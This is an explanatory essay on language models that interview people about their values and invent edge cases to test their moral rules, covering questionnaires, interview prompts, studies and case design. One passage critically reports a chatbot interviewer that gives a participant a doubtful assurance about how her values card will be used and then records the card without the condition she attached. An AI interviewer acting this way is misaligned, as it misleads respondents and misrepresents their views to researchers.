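# Using a language model to interview people and invent edge cases that reveal their values

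## What it means to elicit a person's values

Value elicitation means getting people to express what they care about, and what they think ought to be done, in a form that others can use. Psychologists and decision analysts have long done this with questionnaires and interviews. More recently, researchers have used language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model asks questions in ordinary conversation and invents hypothetical cases for the person to judge.

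Suppose a respondent says that stealing is always wrong. The interviewer model then describes a father with no money who steals bread for his starving child. The respondent finds this theft acceptable and, when the model asks why, says that a child's life matters more than a shop's property. She revises her rule to say that stealing is wrong unless somebody needs the thing to survive. Her first rule was sincere, but anyone applying it on her behalf would have condemned the father.

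In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 ask people when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. One respondent thought stealing was wrong but did not think it immoral to steal bread to survive. Another would accept stealing from a large corporation to feed a family, but not if the thief only wanted to get back at the corporation. The corporation loses the same loaf in both cases, so a rule based only on what was stolen and from whom would miss that this person cared about the thief's motive.

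### Values, normative preferences, tastes and beliefs

In the first example, the respondent's judgement on the father is a normative preference, a view of what ought to be done or allowed. Her reason points to a value, something she cares about for its own sake and uses as a criterion when she chooses. This definition comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria of choice that are "not merely instrumental". The paper gives the example of a person choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open and allow some intimacy, but only the intimacy counts as a value, because opening hours matter to the chooser just as a means to having the dinner.

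A taste is a preference that involves no belief about what anyone ought to do. Somebody who likes reading about tennis does not think that the neighbours should read about it too. Values also differ from factual beliefs. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) separates what a person deems important from what the person takes to be true, but the two are easy to confuse in practice. Two respondents may share every relevant value and still disagree about the father because only one of them assumes that a food bank was open around the corner. An interviewer that never asks about this assumption will mistake their factual disagreement for a moral one.

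Slogans cause a similar confusion. Klingefjord and colleagues imagine a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks a chatbot what to do. "Pro-choice" is a rule and "freedom" is a value in the loose, everyday sense, and neither helps much in deciding how the chatbot should reply. One of their participants supplied a criterion that is easier to check a reply against: whether the reply encourages her to make her own choice without imposing another agenda.

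Researchers disagree about how general a value has to be. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory predominates in empirical research on values, makes generality part of the definition. In *Understanding values* (2022), he writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, and that this separates them from norms and attitudes. Klingefjord and colleagues instead ask what matters to a person in a particular context. Schwartz's view favours broad questions that suit everyone, while theirs favours concrete cases. But Schwartz also gives a good reason to use cases. In his account, people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action would serve one value at the expense of another, as the father's theft would.

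### Why people cannot simply write their values down

Introspection brings up only part of what a person cares about. This is one drawback of replacing the interview with a written statement, which would take less effort. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. The students then went through a master list of 28 objectives and ticked those relevant to them. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had thought of only 6.0 of these unaided, and recognised the other 7.6 when they saw them.

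Ticking a plausible item is easy, and the list may have suggested some objectives that the students didn't already have, but their rankings count against this as a full explanation. On average, 4.0 of a student's ten most important objectives were ones they had recognised on the list but not thought of themselves, and 71% of the students had overlooked at least one of their top five. These were personal decisions, though, and people may find their moral rules easier or harder to recall than their reasons for choosing a school. A follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when the researchers gave them category names, or challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. A human or a model can issue that kind of challenge in conversation.

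Another obstacle is that people can use the same words to mean different things. Li and colleagues point out that a reader who asks for tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve. Moral terms are even more ambiguous. Klingefjord and colleagues looked at an exercise in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. Statements that the AI should always do the right thing and that it should be fun both won broad support. People who vote for "the right thing" may mean quite different things by it, and we can't tell from their votes what each of them meant.

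People also write rules that fail in cases they didn't foresee. One of Li and colleagues' participants, asked which email addresses a piece of software should accept, wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk. The same participant later accepted an address that ended in .edu. The example is useful because email suffixes are a simple matter. The participant had no motive to mislead anyone and no moral conflict to resolve, yet the written rule failed at the first unfamiliar case.

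### What the older tools miss

The fixed questionnaire is the best-tested alternative to a written statement, and the most important one here comes from Schwartz's theory. The original theory names ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and achievement, and the refined version divides them into 19. Schwartz arranges the values on a circle. A person can pursue neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, in one action, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, typically conflict. The circle also divides into four higher-order values. Openness to change and self-enhancement concern a person's own interests (the "personal focus"), while conservation and self-transcendence concern relations with other people (the "social focus").

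The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures the 19 values with 57 items, three for each. Every item describes another person in one sentence; *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The items never use the word "values". Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) explain that this suits people who may not have put their values into words. An earlier survey, which asked people to rate abstract values directly, had worked less well with adolescents and people with less education. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the groups.

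Because of that record, researchers studying chatbots often use the PVQ-RR. Yun and colleagues compared a model's guesses about people's values with their PVQ-RR scores, and Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used the questionnaire to look for shifts after a conversation with a model. Rahman and colleagues also distinguish a person's broad ordering of values, which usually changes slowly, over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to the context. A score that moves within an hour may therefore reflect only the priorities of the moment.

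The questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives each value, but it doesn't record what they think ought to be done in any particular case. A respondent who scores high on both concern for the protection of all people and compliance with laws could still think either that the father may take the bread or that he may not. All respondents also get the same 57 items, whatever they have answered so far, and have no room to explain.

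Real-life choices, which economists call revealed preferences, are useful evidence because people make them with something at stake, but they don't show people's reasons. Someone who books a quiet restaurant may love intimate conversation, or the noisy place next door may have been full. Real-life choices also rarely involve the relevant edge cases, since most people never have to decide whether to steal in order to eat.

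With labelled examples, researchers choose the cases and people judge each one. The ETHICS dataset pairs short scenarios with labels such as "unacceptable". Klingefjord and colleagues object that such scenarios tend to be simple and have clear answers, unlike the morally ambiguous questions that people bring to chatbots. AI companies train their models using a related method in which paid workers compare pairs of model outputs. Each comparison records which output the worker preferred, but not why. Active learning, an older machine-learning technique, makes labelling more efficient because the program picks the example whose label would be most informative. However, it can pick only from a pool assembled beforehand, and the response it collects is still a label.

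Written instructions let the author give reasons. They include the paragraph that a user types into a chatbot and the "constitution", a short list of principles that some developers use to train their models. Their weakness, as the .edu example showed, is that the author has to anticipate every difficult case alone.

### The adaptive, free-form corner

Li and colleagues classified the machine-learning methods among these tools by whether the questions adapt to earlier answers and whether people can answer freely or only label examples. The scheme extends easily to questionnaires.

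| | Set answers or labels | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions do not adapt** | PVQ-RR, labelled datasets | Written instructions, constitutions |
| **Questions adapt to the answers** | Active learning | Model-run interview |

Observed choices don't fit the table well because nobody asks a question. Li and colleagues found no existing machine-learning method in the bottom right corner and proposed filling it with generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model generates the questions and interprets the answers. In their version, the model could ask open-ended questions, ask yes-or-no questions, or make up concrete cases for the person to judge. In most of their comparisons using GPT-4, the resulting predictions were better than those based on a paragraph the user had written, although the advantage was not statistically significant for the moral questions.

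Human interviewers have always asked follow-up questions and listened to free answers, so combining the two was new only in machine learning. Li and colleagues present their work partly as a test of whether models could take over from human researchers. Using a model makes it easier to conduct interviews on a large scale. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked with people in 159 countries and 70 languages, which no team of human interviewers could easily match.

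The whole procedure is a loop followed by a test:

1. The interviewer model asks a question or presents an edge case, a hypothetical situation near the boundary of a rule or value.
2. The respondent answers in her own words. For a case, she gives a verdict such as "permissible", ideally with a reason.
3. The system adds the question and the answer to the transcript.
4. The interviewer model reads the transcript so far and produces the next question. This may be a probe, which asks the respondent to explain or specify what she just said. The loop runs until time is up or the model has no more to ask.
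5. A predictor, often the same language model under different instructions, reads the finished transcript and estimates the respondent's verdicts on new cases.
6. The respondent judges those held-out cases herself, and the researchers compare her verdicts with the estimates.

Interview systems differ in how much they let the model decide. The system in *Can AI interview?* (2026), for example, can write its own follow-up questions but must take its main questions from a list the researchers wrote.

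Li and colleagues express the aim as a quantity to minimise, on average across people:

$$\alpha \cdot C(s) + \beta \cdot A(f, \hat{f}(s))$$

Here $s$ is the transcript, $C(s)$ measures the respondent's time and effort, $f$ is the respondent's own judgements, and $\hat{f}(s)$ is the predictor's. $A$ measures the gap between the two sets of judgements, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort to accept for a closer match. The formula treats $f$ as fixed before the interview begins, but the wording of a question can change the answer, and a respondent may change her mind as she talks. A predictor could then match her final judgements very well without revealing what she thought beforehand.

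Adaptive interviewing does not guarantee an accurate picture of a person's values either. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) gave 46 adults an hour-long adaptive interview and then had a model predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. The model's predictions were not reliably better than guessing the majority answer, whichever part of the transcript it used, and adaptive follow-up questions did no better than fixed ones. With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but it does show that a long, adaptive interview can leave out what determines a person's judgments.

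### Who wants the result

A personal AI assistant needs to be accurate about one individual's values. Yun and colleagues note that people already ask chatbots to write strategic emails to their boss and to advise on whether to leave a partner, and that misreading someone's values becomes riskier as assistants act with more autonomy. For this purpose, a correct prediction may be enough, even if nobody can explain its basis.

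Companies that write rules for AI behaviour need something they can generalise to many users and defend in public, so reasons matter more. In August 2025 OpenAI described how it had collected the views of over 1,000 people worldwide and, after internal review, used them to update its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Klingefjord and colleagues came closer to an interview by having a chatbot question 500 Americans about the values that should guide its answers to divisive requests. The participants then judged which of the collected values were wiser. Anthropic says its own interviews help shape how it builds Claude, and that it shares the findings with policymakers.

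In public consultation, an interview can also prepare an AI agent to represent a person who isn't present. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 746 people in which an AI agent interviewed each participant, then argued on their behalf with other agents about how to divide an AI safety budget. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone, though most would rather have taken part themselves. In a separate experiment with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less gained more influence over the final budget, so an agent can represent a person's view accurately and still have less influence than one that writes more.

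## How a model conducts an open-ended interview about values

Before the interview starts, researchers give the model a prompt that the respondent never sees. These written instructions cover the model's role, the questions it has to ask and how it should behave. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) published the complete prompts for their interviews about migration policy in Germany. An opinion about whom a country should admit is a normative preference, and people can hold one firmly without ever having put the values behind it into words.

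### Instructions and the interview guide

The prompt tells the model to act as a skilled interviewer who wants to learn how respondents think about migration, where their opinions come from and which experiences shaped them. The model first explains that there are no right or wrong answers, then works through the interview guide, the list of questions that every interview should cover. It begins by asking respondents for their general opinion of immigration and migration policy. It then asks about events that influenced this opinion, a typical person who has come to Germany in the past ten years, the political parties' record, and the measures respondents would like to see.

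Asking respondents about a typical migrant can reveal a factual disagreement behind a moral one, since one may picture a refugee family and another a young man looking for work.

In some interviews, the researchers gave the model a longer version of the prompt that adds rules on neutrality. The model may ask what someone thinks of Germany's Skilled Immigration Act, but it may not add that the Act is important for the economy. It also may not tell respondents that they have made an important point, because praise would hint at which answers the interviewer wants. It can say "I understand" or say nothing.

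Instructions that work with one model may fail with another, so anyone who changes the model has to test the interview again. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the interviews began in autumn 2025, and the researchers tried it with the prompts they had developed for GPT-4o. GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o.

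### Fixed questions or invented ones

Designers must also decide how many of the questions the model may invent. In some earlier systems, including one that Chopra and Haaland described in 2023, the model made up its own questions under broad headings. *Can AI interview?* instead limits the model to the researchers' main questions.

Its system divides the interviewing among three "agents". Each is the same small language model running under different instructions:

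- The classification agent makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the respondent has already answered the next main question.
- The reformulation agent rewords a main question, when necessary, to fit what the respondent has said.
- The probing agent writes follow-up questions, using the answers so far and some sample probes from the guide.

Suppose a guide on stealing includes the main question "Can need ever excuse theft?" If the respondent has already said that a starving child justifies theft, the classification agent returns a yes and the system skips the question. If she has only mentioned that she grew up poor, the reformulation agent might refer to her childhood before asking the question. After she answers, the probing agent might ask what kind of need she means.

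Wuttke and colleagues chose an approach in between. They instructed their model to cover the whole interview guide, but to follow up on anything respondents brought up themselves before returning to the guide.

Fixed main questions make answers easier to compare, because a difference between two answers is less likely to come from the interviewer. Comparability matters a great deal in a public consultation but little for a personal assistant, which only has to understand one person. A model with more freedom to choose its questions can pursue a concern that the researchers never thought of. Neither study compared the two designs directly, so neither shows how many values a fixed list misses.

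A fixed list doesn't prevent breakdowns either. On the first day of interviews for *Can AI interview?*, the system repeated questions and, in one conversation, produced long passages unrelated to the interview. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system.

### Probing, and knowing when to stop

People usually answer a main question by stating a position, so the interviewer needs probes to find out what lies behind it. The longer prompt from Wuttke and colleagues describes four kinds of probes.

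| Kind of probe | What it asks for | Example, translated from German |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | The meaning of a vague or very short statement | "You mentioned that migration is 'complicated'. What exactly do you mean by that?" |
| Narrative | A detailed account of an event | "How did you personally experience the migration debate in 2015?" |
| Experiential | An example from the respondent's own life | "What direct experiences have you had with people from migrant backgrounds?" |
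| Explanatory | The respondent's theory of why something happened | "Why do you think German migration policy developed in this direction?" |

The explanatory probes are about causes, but an interviewer looking for values needs to ask why something matters to the respondent. Someone can explain at length how a housing shortage turned voters against immigration without revealing whether she thinks the shortage is a good reason to restrict it.

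The same prompt has the model check after each answer, before it probes again, whether the respondent has fully answered, whether anything needs clarifying, whether a deeper question would be worthwhile, and whether there have already been too many. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that makes such decisions in separate steps. Before each probe, a classification agent checks whether the respondent has refused to answer. After each probe, another checks whether there have been enough follow-up questions. If either is the case, the interview moves on.

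The guide in *Can AI interview?* also allowed at most five probes per main question. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached 44 questions, the most the guide allowed. Together with GPT-5's excessive probing, this suggests that models of that period were better at producing another question than at judging when to stop. A fixed limit is crude, since some answers deserve more probes than others, but it protects respondents from endless questioning.

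### From a slogan to a value

Klingefjord and colleagues designed their 2024 interview to elicit the other kind of "why". Participants chose one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT, such as the Christian girl's question about abortion or a parent's question about a son who refuses to do his homework. They told a GPT-4 chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People usually begin with goals, rules or slogans.

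To get past these, the chatbot asks what the respondent pays attention to when making a choice. The paper shows why this is more informative than the name of a value by describing three values that could all be called honesty. One person watches for the limits of her evidence, another for ways a listener could misunderstand him, and a third for whether what she is saying feels true to herself. An assistant that added caveats to everything would please the first and might strike the third as evasive.

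The chatbot usually starts by asking what the respondent pays attention to when he makes a choice based on the value he has named. If he has given a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule makes possible. Someone who says that stealing is always wrong might answer that people should be able to count on keeping what they have worked for. If the respondent can't answer, the chatbot can ask about a time he lived by the value and what he paid attention to then. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about somebody he admires for living that way.

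The chatbot is also instructed to check that the things on the respondent's list are not just means to an end. A second prompt then turns the list into a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a few things to pay attention to. The respondent can ask for changes until satisfied with the card.

Klingefjord and colleagues give another reason to ask about choices and stories. They argue that people learn what to attend to only by living by a value, so they can't easily pick up the details from a stirring speech or social pressure. They limit this claim to sincere respondents; someone who wanted to mislead the chatbot could make up a story.

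### One conversation from start to finish

The paper includes one complete conversation about the Christian girl's question. The participant began by saying that the girl shouldn't have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and it would be murder. The chatbot asked the participant to describe a personal experience of making a decision based on these values. She quoted the commandment "Thou shalt not kill" but didn't describe an experience.

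The chatbot tried again, asking about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. When the chatbot asked what stood out when she looked back, she said that her faith had matured, that she had changed her mind about being pro-choice, and that she now thought about how others would feel. She also remembered how scared she had been, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions.

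She then said the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said it did both, repeating the words of the question. Her answer may therefore show little more than acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes.

After seven answers, the chatbot presented a card called "Religious Adherence", which says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists four things to pay attention to: situations in which those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

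The conversation revealed the experience behind the participant's view and that she had once thought otherwise, which no vote on a slogan could have shown. The card preserves much less of this. It omits her verdict on abortion, and a reply that helped a pro-choice Christian follow her own beliefs would satisfy it. It also omits the participant's concern for how others would feel, and it includes the words "loyalty" and "blessing", which she never used. Those words may have come from somebody else's card, because the system shows the respondent an existing card when the new one closely resembles it. The paper doesn't say whether that happened here.

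The participant also objected to the card's scope. She accepted it for Christians, but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only ChatGPT's conversations with her. That was hard to reconcile with the study's purpose of combining many people's cards into a single target for training a model. She refused again, the chatbot repeated its assurance, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and ended the conversation, and the printed card doesn't mention her condition.

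### What it means that 97% reached a card

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of their participants ended up with a values card, including people who started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The median participant finished the whole process, including the later judgements of which values were wiser, in 15 minutes. Both results are good evidence that the procedure is workable.

It is much weaker evidence that the cards are accurate, because the model writes the card and the respondent only has to accept it. At the end of the conversation above, the chatbot treated the card as submitted even though the participant had just attached a condition to it.

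The participants' own ratings give a little evidence that the chatbot captured their values. After the study, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. People whose first message sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about, which counts against the idea that the chatbot was talking them out of their convictions. But a polite, sensible-sounding summary is easy to approve of, even when it leaves out something important. A more demanding test would check whether participants could pick their own card out from similar ones, or whether the card predicted how they judged new replies.

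### Comparisons with human interviewers

In *Can AI interview?*, researchers randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or a human interviewer, and everyone used the same chat window. The AI ran on a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to host themselves. The two human interviewers had some training but weren't experts. The students talked about times when they had or hadn't asked for help with their studies, so the results are about interviewing in general and apply only indirectly to interviews about values.

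| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average time to write a follow-up question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Average text from the student per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
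| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Questions skipped | 22 | 0 |

The AI collected about 65% more text, mainly because it wrote questions much faster. The students' individual answers to the AI were shorter, though this difference could be due to chance.

For value interviews, specificity matters more than volume, because a detailed account of a particular situation shows what the person noticed and weighed. The study is too small to settle much about specificity. Its results are compatible with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, or an AI advantage of up to about 0.4. Without the first day, when only the human interviews were usable and scored unusually low, the human advantage could be almost a full point. Even a precise result would leave part of the question open, because an answer can be specific and relevant without revealing anything the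 person values.

The clearest sign of a problem with the AI interviews is the 22 skipped questions, all from five of the 20 students the AI interviewed. Those students may have felt less rude declining to answer a machine, treated the conversation as a survey, or found the constant probing repetitive. The researchers couldn't tell which. In an interview about values, the first explanation would be partly good news, since people would feel free to keep private matters private, but the transcript would still lack the reasons they declined to give.

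Gårdhus and colleagues also report encouraging results from a pilot study of their platform. They identify the pilot as this same experiment, although the participant counts differ by one, so its results don't independently confirm the findings.

Both sides were at a disadvantage in the comparison. Typed chat deprives human interviewers of tone of voice and much of their ability to build trust, while a larger model would probably have asked better questions. The study doesn't show that a model can replace an expert, who can change course when an unexpected theme comes up. Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier work by Cuevas and colleagues (2025) as evidence that interviews by language models yield less rich material than interviews by experts.

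### Interviews on the scale of a survey

Few projects could afford experts for hundreds of interviews, so in the migration study a model conducted them. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to speak with the model, type to it, or choose between the two. The main analysis included only 571 interviews. The researchers lost about a quarter of the respondents because people had to copy an identification code by hand and the records could not be matched. Others gave up, especially those who had to speak. Of the 346 people who could choose, 249 preferred to type.

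People who finished the interview rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and a large majority thought the conversation captured their individual views better than the questionnaire that followed. Many would still have preferred an ordinary questionnaire next time, particularly those who had typed their answers. Typing takes effort, and the typed answers became steadily shorter after about ten exchanges.

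This limits how much an interviewer can probe. The conversation about abortion reached a card after seven answers, before the point where people in the German study began to tire. The AI interviews in *Can AI interview?* averaged 31 questions. Speaking is less tiring and produced about twice as many words per person, so it may suit longer interviews if respondents are comfortable with it.

The transcripts also contained information that the questionnaire had missed. Supporters of the centre-left SPD and the liberal FDP placed themselves fairly close together on an 11-point scale from easier to more restricted immigration, averaging 5.2 and about 6.5. In conversation, 19% of the SPD supporters' remarks concerned social cohesion, compared with 9% of the FDP supporters'. Wuttke and colleagues present this result as exploratory, but it suggests that people with similar positions can have different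 concerns.

Although the interviewer had instructions to ask about reasons and experiences, about half of the remarks in every party's group only made a claim or passed a judgement. Causal reasoning made up 12% to 21% of remarks, and personal anecdotes about a tenth. A value interview that relied on people to volunteer reasons and experiences would probably get fewer of them.

### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

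Anthropic ran a far larger study. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account on its Claude chatbot to talk with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. In total, 80,508 people took part. As in the student study, the interviewer had a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers.

One of the set questions was what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many people first talked about productivity. The interviewer then asked what that would make possible, and many answers changed. People who had wanted to automate their emails talked about spending more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia said that greater efficiency had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

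In Klingefjord and colleagues' terms, automating email was a means to an end, and the probe uncovered the value behind it. An assistant that knew only about the emails might help someone take on more work, which would defeat the purpose. Anthropic concludes that the wish for automation was "in actuality" a wish for family time. But people almost always give an answer when asked what lies behind a wish, and nobody has to defend wanting time with family. Some of these people may have wanted both better work and more family time, or may have thought of their families only because the interviewer asked for something deeper. Comparing them with similar people who had to choose between better work and more free time, without the probe, would help distinguish these possibilities.

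Anthropic's method of sorting the interviews hides some of this complexity. Claude assigned each person's hopes to a single main category, such as professional excellence (18.8%) or time freedom (11.1%), so someone who cared about both counted towards only one.

The number of interviews also can't make up for the fact that all of the respondents used Claude and, as Anthropic notes, had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. They were also talking to a product of the company asking for their opinions. The interviewer asked about hopes first and then about developments that would go against them, which may have made people dwell on the positive and on conflicts between the two. The interviews are a rich source of things people might want from AI, but the percentages describe Claude users who accepted an invitation, not the public.

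### Data without understanding

A more basic objection is that interviews like these yield data without meaning. A human interviewer is supposed to come away understanding how the person views the world and themselves. *Can AI interview?* calls this "cognitive empathy," a term from the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco. A model can collect thousands of transcripts without any researcher gaining that understanding. Word and character counts don't help, since a short phrase can matter more than a long speech. Even the specificity scores came from coders who rated each answer separately from the conversation around it.

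The objection is strongest when a model also reads the interviews. Claude conducted Anthropic's interviews, classified them and picked out representative quotations. A small team of researchers also analysed the results, but a team that size could not read all 80,508 interviews closely.

The best reply is that people mean something by their answers whoever asks the questions, and a researcher can read the transcript later to understand what they meant. Anyone who reads the conversation about abortion will learn more about that participant than her card contains, including the reservation the chatbot missed. Respondents can also correct a bad interpretation, if the system records their corrections. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the full transcripts and have people read a sample of them.

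The interviewer still needs to understand the answers during the interview, because a later reader can't ask the question that the model missed. A person who had noticed the participant's reservation might have asked her how ChatGPT should answer a Muslim girl with the same problem.

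## How a model invents edge cases and what the verdicts reveal

A question about the Muslim girl would have been an edge case, because neither the participant's card nor her objection to it settled what ChatGPT should do for someone of another faith.

Judging a case is easier than anticipating it. The participant whose rule allowed only .com and co.uk addresses could accept a .edu address when it came up. To write a rule that allowed for it, the participant would have had to remember .edu and every other unusual address while writing.

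Li and colleagues also found that people overestimate how much their written rules cover. Participants who had described their views in a paragraph rated its coverage on a seven-point scale, then judged the test cases and rated it again. The average rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8 for the moral questions and from 5.3 to 3.9 for preferences about articles. The two rating questions were worded differently, which may account for some of the drop.

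### The instructions behind the cases

Li and colleagues' prompt for generating edge cases is short. GPT-4 received it again before each new case, and for the moral questions it had six parts:

1. The goal, which was to learn when the respondent would and wouldn't think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread.
2. A request for an edge case that would reveal as much as possible about the respondent's view under different circumstances.
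3. An instruction to cover a different aspect of the matter from the earlier cases.
4. An example, which asked whether stealing the loaf is ethical if you are starving to death and the bread would otherwise go to waste.
5. The cases so far, with the respondent's answers.
6. A final request for the most informative case, in a fixed format: the word "Situation", then the case and nothing else.

GPT-4 can build on the earlier answers because they are in the prompt. The fixed format keeps it from adding praise or commentary. But the prompt includes no method for scoring the alternatives, so GPT-4 has to choose the "most informative" case without one.

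The demand for a new aspect discourages GPT-4 from asking about starvation five times in a row, but it also discourages close comparisons. If a respondent has just excused a father who stole for his starving child, a good next case might keep the same father and child and add a food bank nearby. GPT-4 may avoid that case because it repeats nearly everything in the last one.

The example in the prompt also sets a poor precedent because it combines two possible excuses. Someone who answers yes may be thinking of the starvation, the waste or both. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its yes-or-no and open-ended questions "bite-sized", but they left this instruction out of the prompt for edge cases. A better prompt might tell the model to pick an earlier case, change one fact and repeat the rest.

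### Six cases about a loaf of bread

GPT-4 had no such instruction when it wrote a case about a thief who steals from a large corporation to feed a family. The thief is not in immediate physical need, and the corporation wouldn't notice the loss. The participant who answered would accept theft from a corporation for that purpose, but not for revenge.

The participant contrasted this with revenge, which GPT-4 had not mentioned. But someone who steals for revenge may not be feeding anyone, so the participant may have been objecting to the spite or to the lack of a hungry family. The answer also doesn't show whether stealing from a small bakery would have been acceptable.

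Changing one fact at a time would separate these possibilities. The cases below are for the respondent who decided that stealing is wrong unless somebody needs the thing to survive. In the first, a father whose child is starving takes a loaf from a baker who has plenty. The father has no money and no other way to get food. Each later case changes one fact from the first. The verdicts are invented for illustration.

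| Case | Verdict | Rule that fits so far | Rival rule it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The father takes the loaf for his starving child | Permissible | A parent may steal to feed a hungry child | Stealing is always wrong |
| 2. The child has only missed lunch | Not permissible | A parent may steal to keep a child from starving | Any hunger excuses theft |
| 3. The starving child is a stranger's | Permissible | Anyone may steal to keep a child from starving | People may steal only for their own children |
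| 4. The baker needs the loaf for his own starving child | Not permissible | As before, but only if the owner can spare the food | A starving child's need always outweighs ownership |
| 5. A food bank nearby would feed the child today | Not permissible | As before, but only if there is no other way to get food | A starving child may have any food the owner can spare |
| 6. The father takes the loaf mainly to hurt the baker, but the child eats it | Permissible | The same rule, whatever the thief's motive | Theft is excusable only if the thief acts out of concern |

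The fourth case contradicts the rule she started with, since the father's child does need the loaf to survive. The fifth shows that "need" was ambiguous. She might say that her rule always excluded this theft, because a child who can eat at the food bank doesn't need the baker's loaf. Either way, someone applying her rule now knows what to do.

Li and colleagues' participant never got the sixth case. It keeps the hungry child and changes only the motive, so a participant who still objected would be objecting to the spite.

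All six cases involve a child, so the final rule may not extend to a starving adult. The cases could also miss the effect of combining facts. This respondent accepts a spiteful father and a stranger with good intentions, but she might condemn a spiteful stranger. She has judged only six of the 32 cases that are possible with two versions of each of the five facts.

### Kinds of case

Two cases that differ in only one fact are a matched pair. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, give the example of a queue at a deli. A customer who only wants a glass of tap water can usually go to the front, but one who wants a soda probably can't, even if both would take equally long to serve. If a respondent agrees with both judgements, the length of the delay can't explain why she treats the two customers differently.

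A small change in wording can greatly change people's moral ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people gave someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves an average rating of 2.56, where higher numbers mean more moral. When the researchers replaced "things for themselves" with "food for their children", the average fell to −0.32. The ratings also became more spread out, so the reworded case better distinguishes respondents. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave the two versions nearly the same rating, 3.70 and 3.81. An interviewer model that misses this difference might never include the change in its questions. The result doesn't show whether newer or larger models also miss it.

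In an escalating series, each case goes further in the same direction. An interviewer could ask about a child who has missed one meal, then a day's meals, then three days' meals, and see where the verdict changes. This helps when a respondent uses a word like "desperate" without saying how bad things have to be.

Some series also add new considerations from one case to the next. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 3,302 series of five dilemmas each and tested them on nine language models. In their example, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet. A stranger who doesn't seem familiar with the wallet then claims it, and finally pulls out a knife. A person might hand over the wallet at every stage, at first out of honesty and at the end out of fear. The series shows whether a verdict stays the same as pressure grows, but it can't isolate the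 reason for a change. As with any fixed order, earlier cases may also influence later answers.

In a conflict case, two things the respondent values favour different verdicts. Researchers often look for conflicts on which people disagree. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) built 60 scenarios about killing, lawbreaking and deception from dilemmas that an earlier dataset had classed as highly ambiguous, because people tend to judge clear-cut ones the same way. Ambiguous cases suit an interview too, but a respondent who is completely torn may give opposite verdicts on different days, so the hardest case isn't always the most informative.

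A counterexample tests a rule the respondent has already stated. The interviewer looks for a case in which following the rule leads to a result she is likely to reject, as with the baker's starving child. She can then revise the rule or decide her verdict was mistaken. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and verdicts reflective equilibrium. Counterexamples are efficient because one case can show a rule is incomplete, but the respondent may feel the interviewer has set a trap.

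These kinds of cases work well together because a counterexample shows that a rule fails somewhere, a matched pair can identify the fact responsible, and a series can show when that fact starts to matter.

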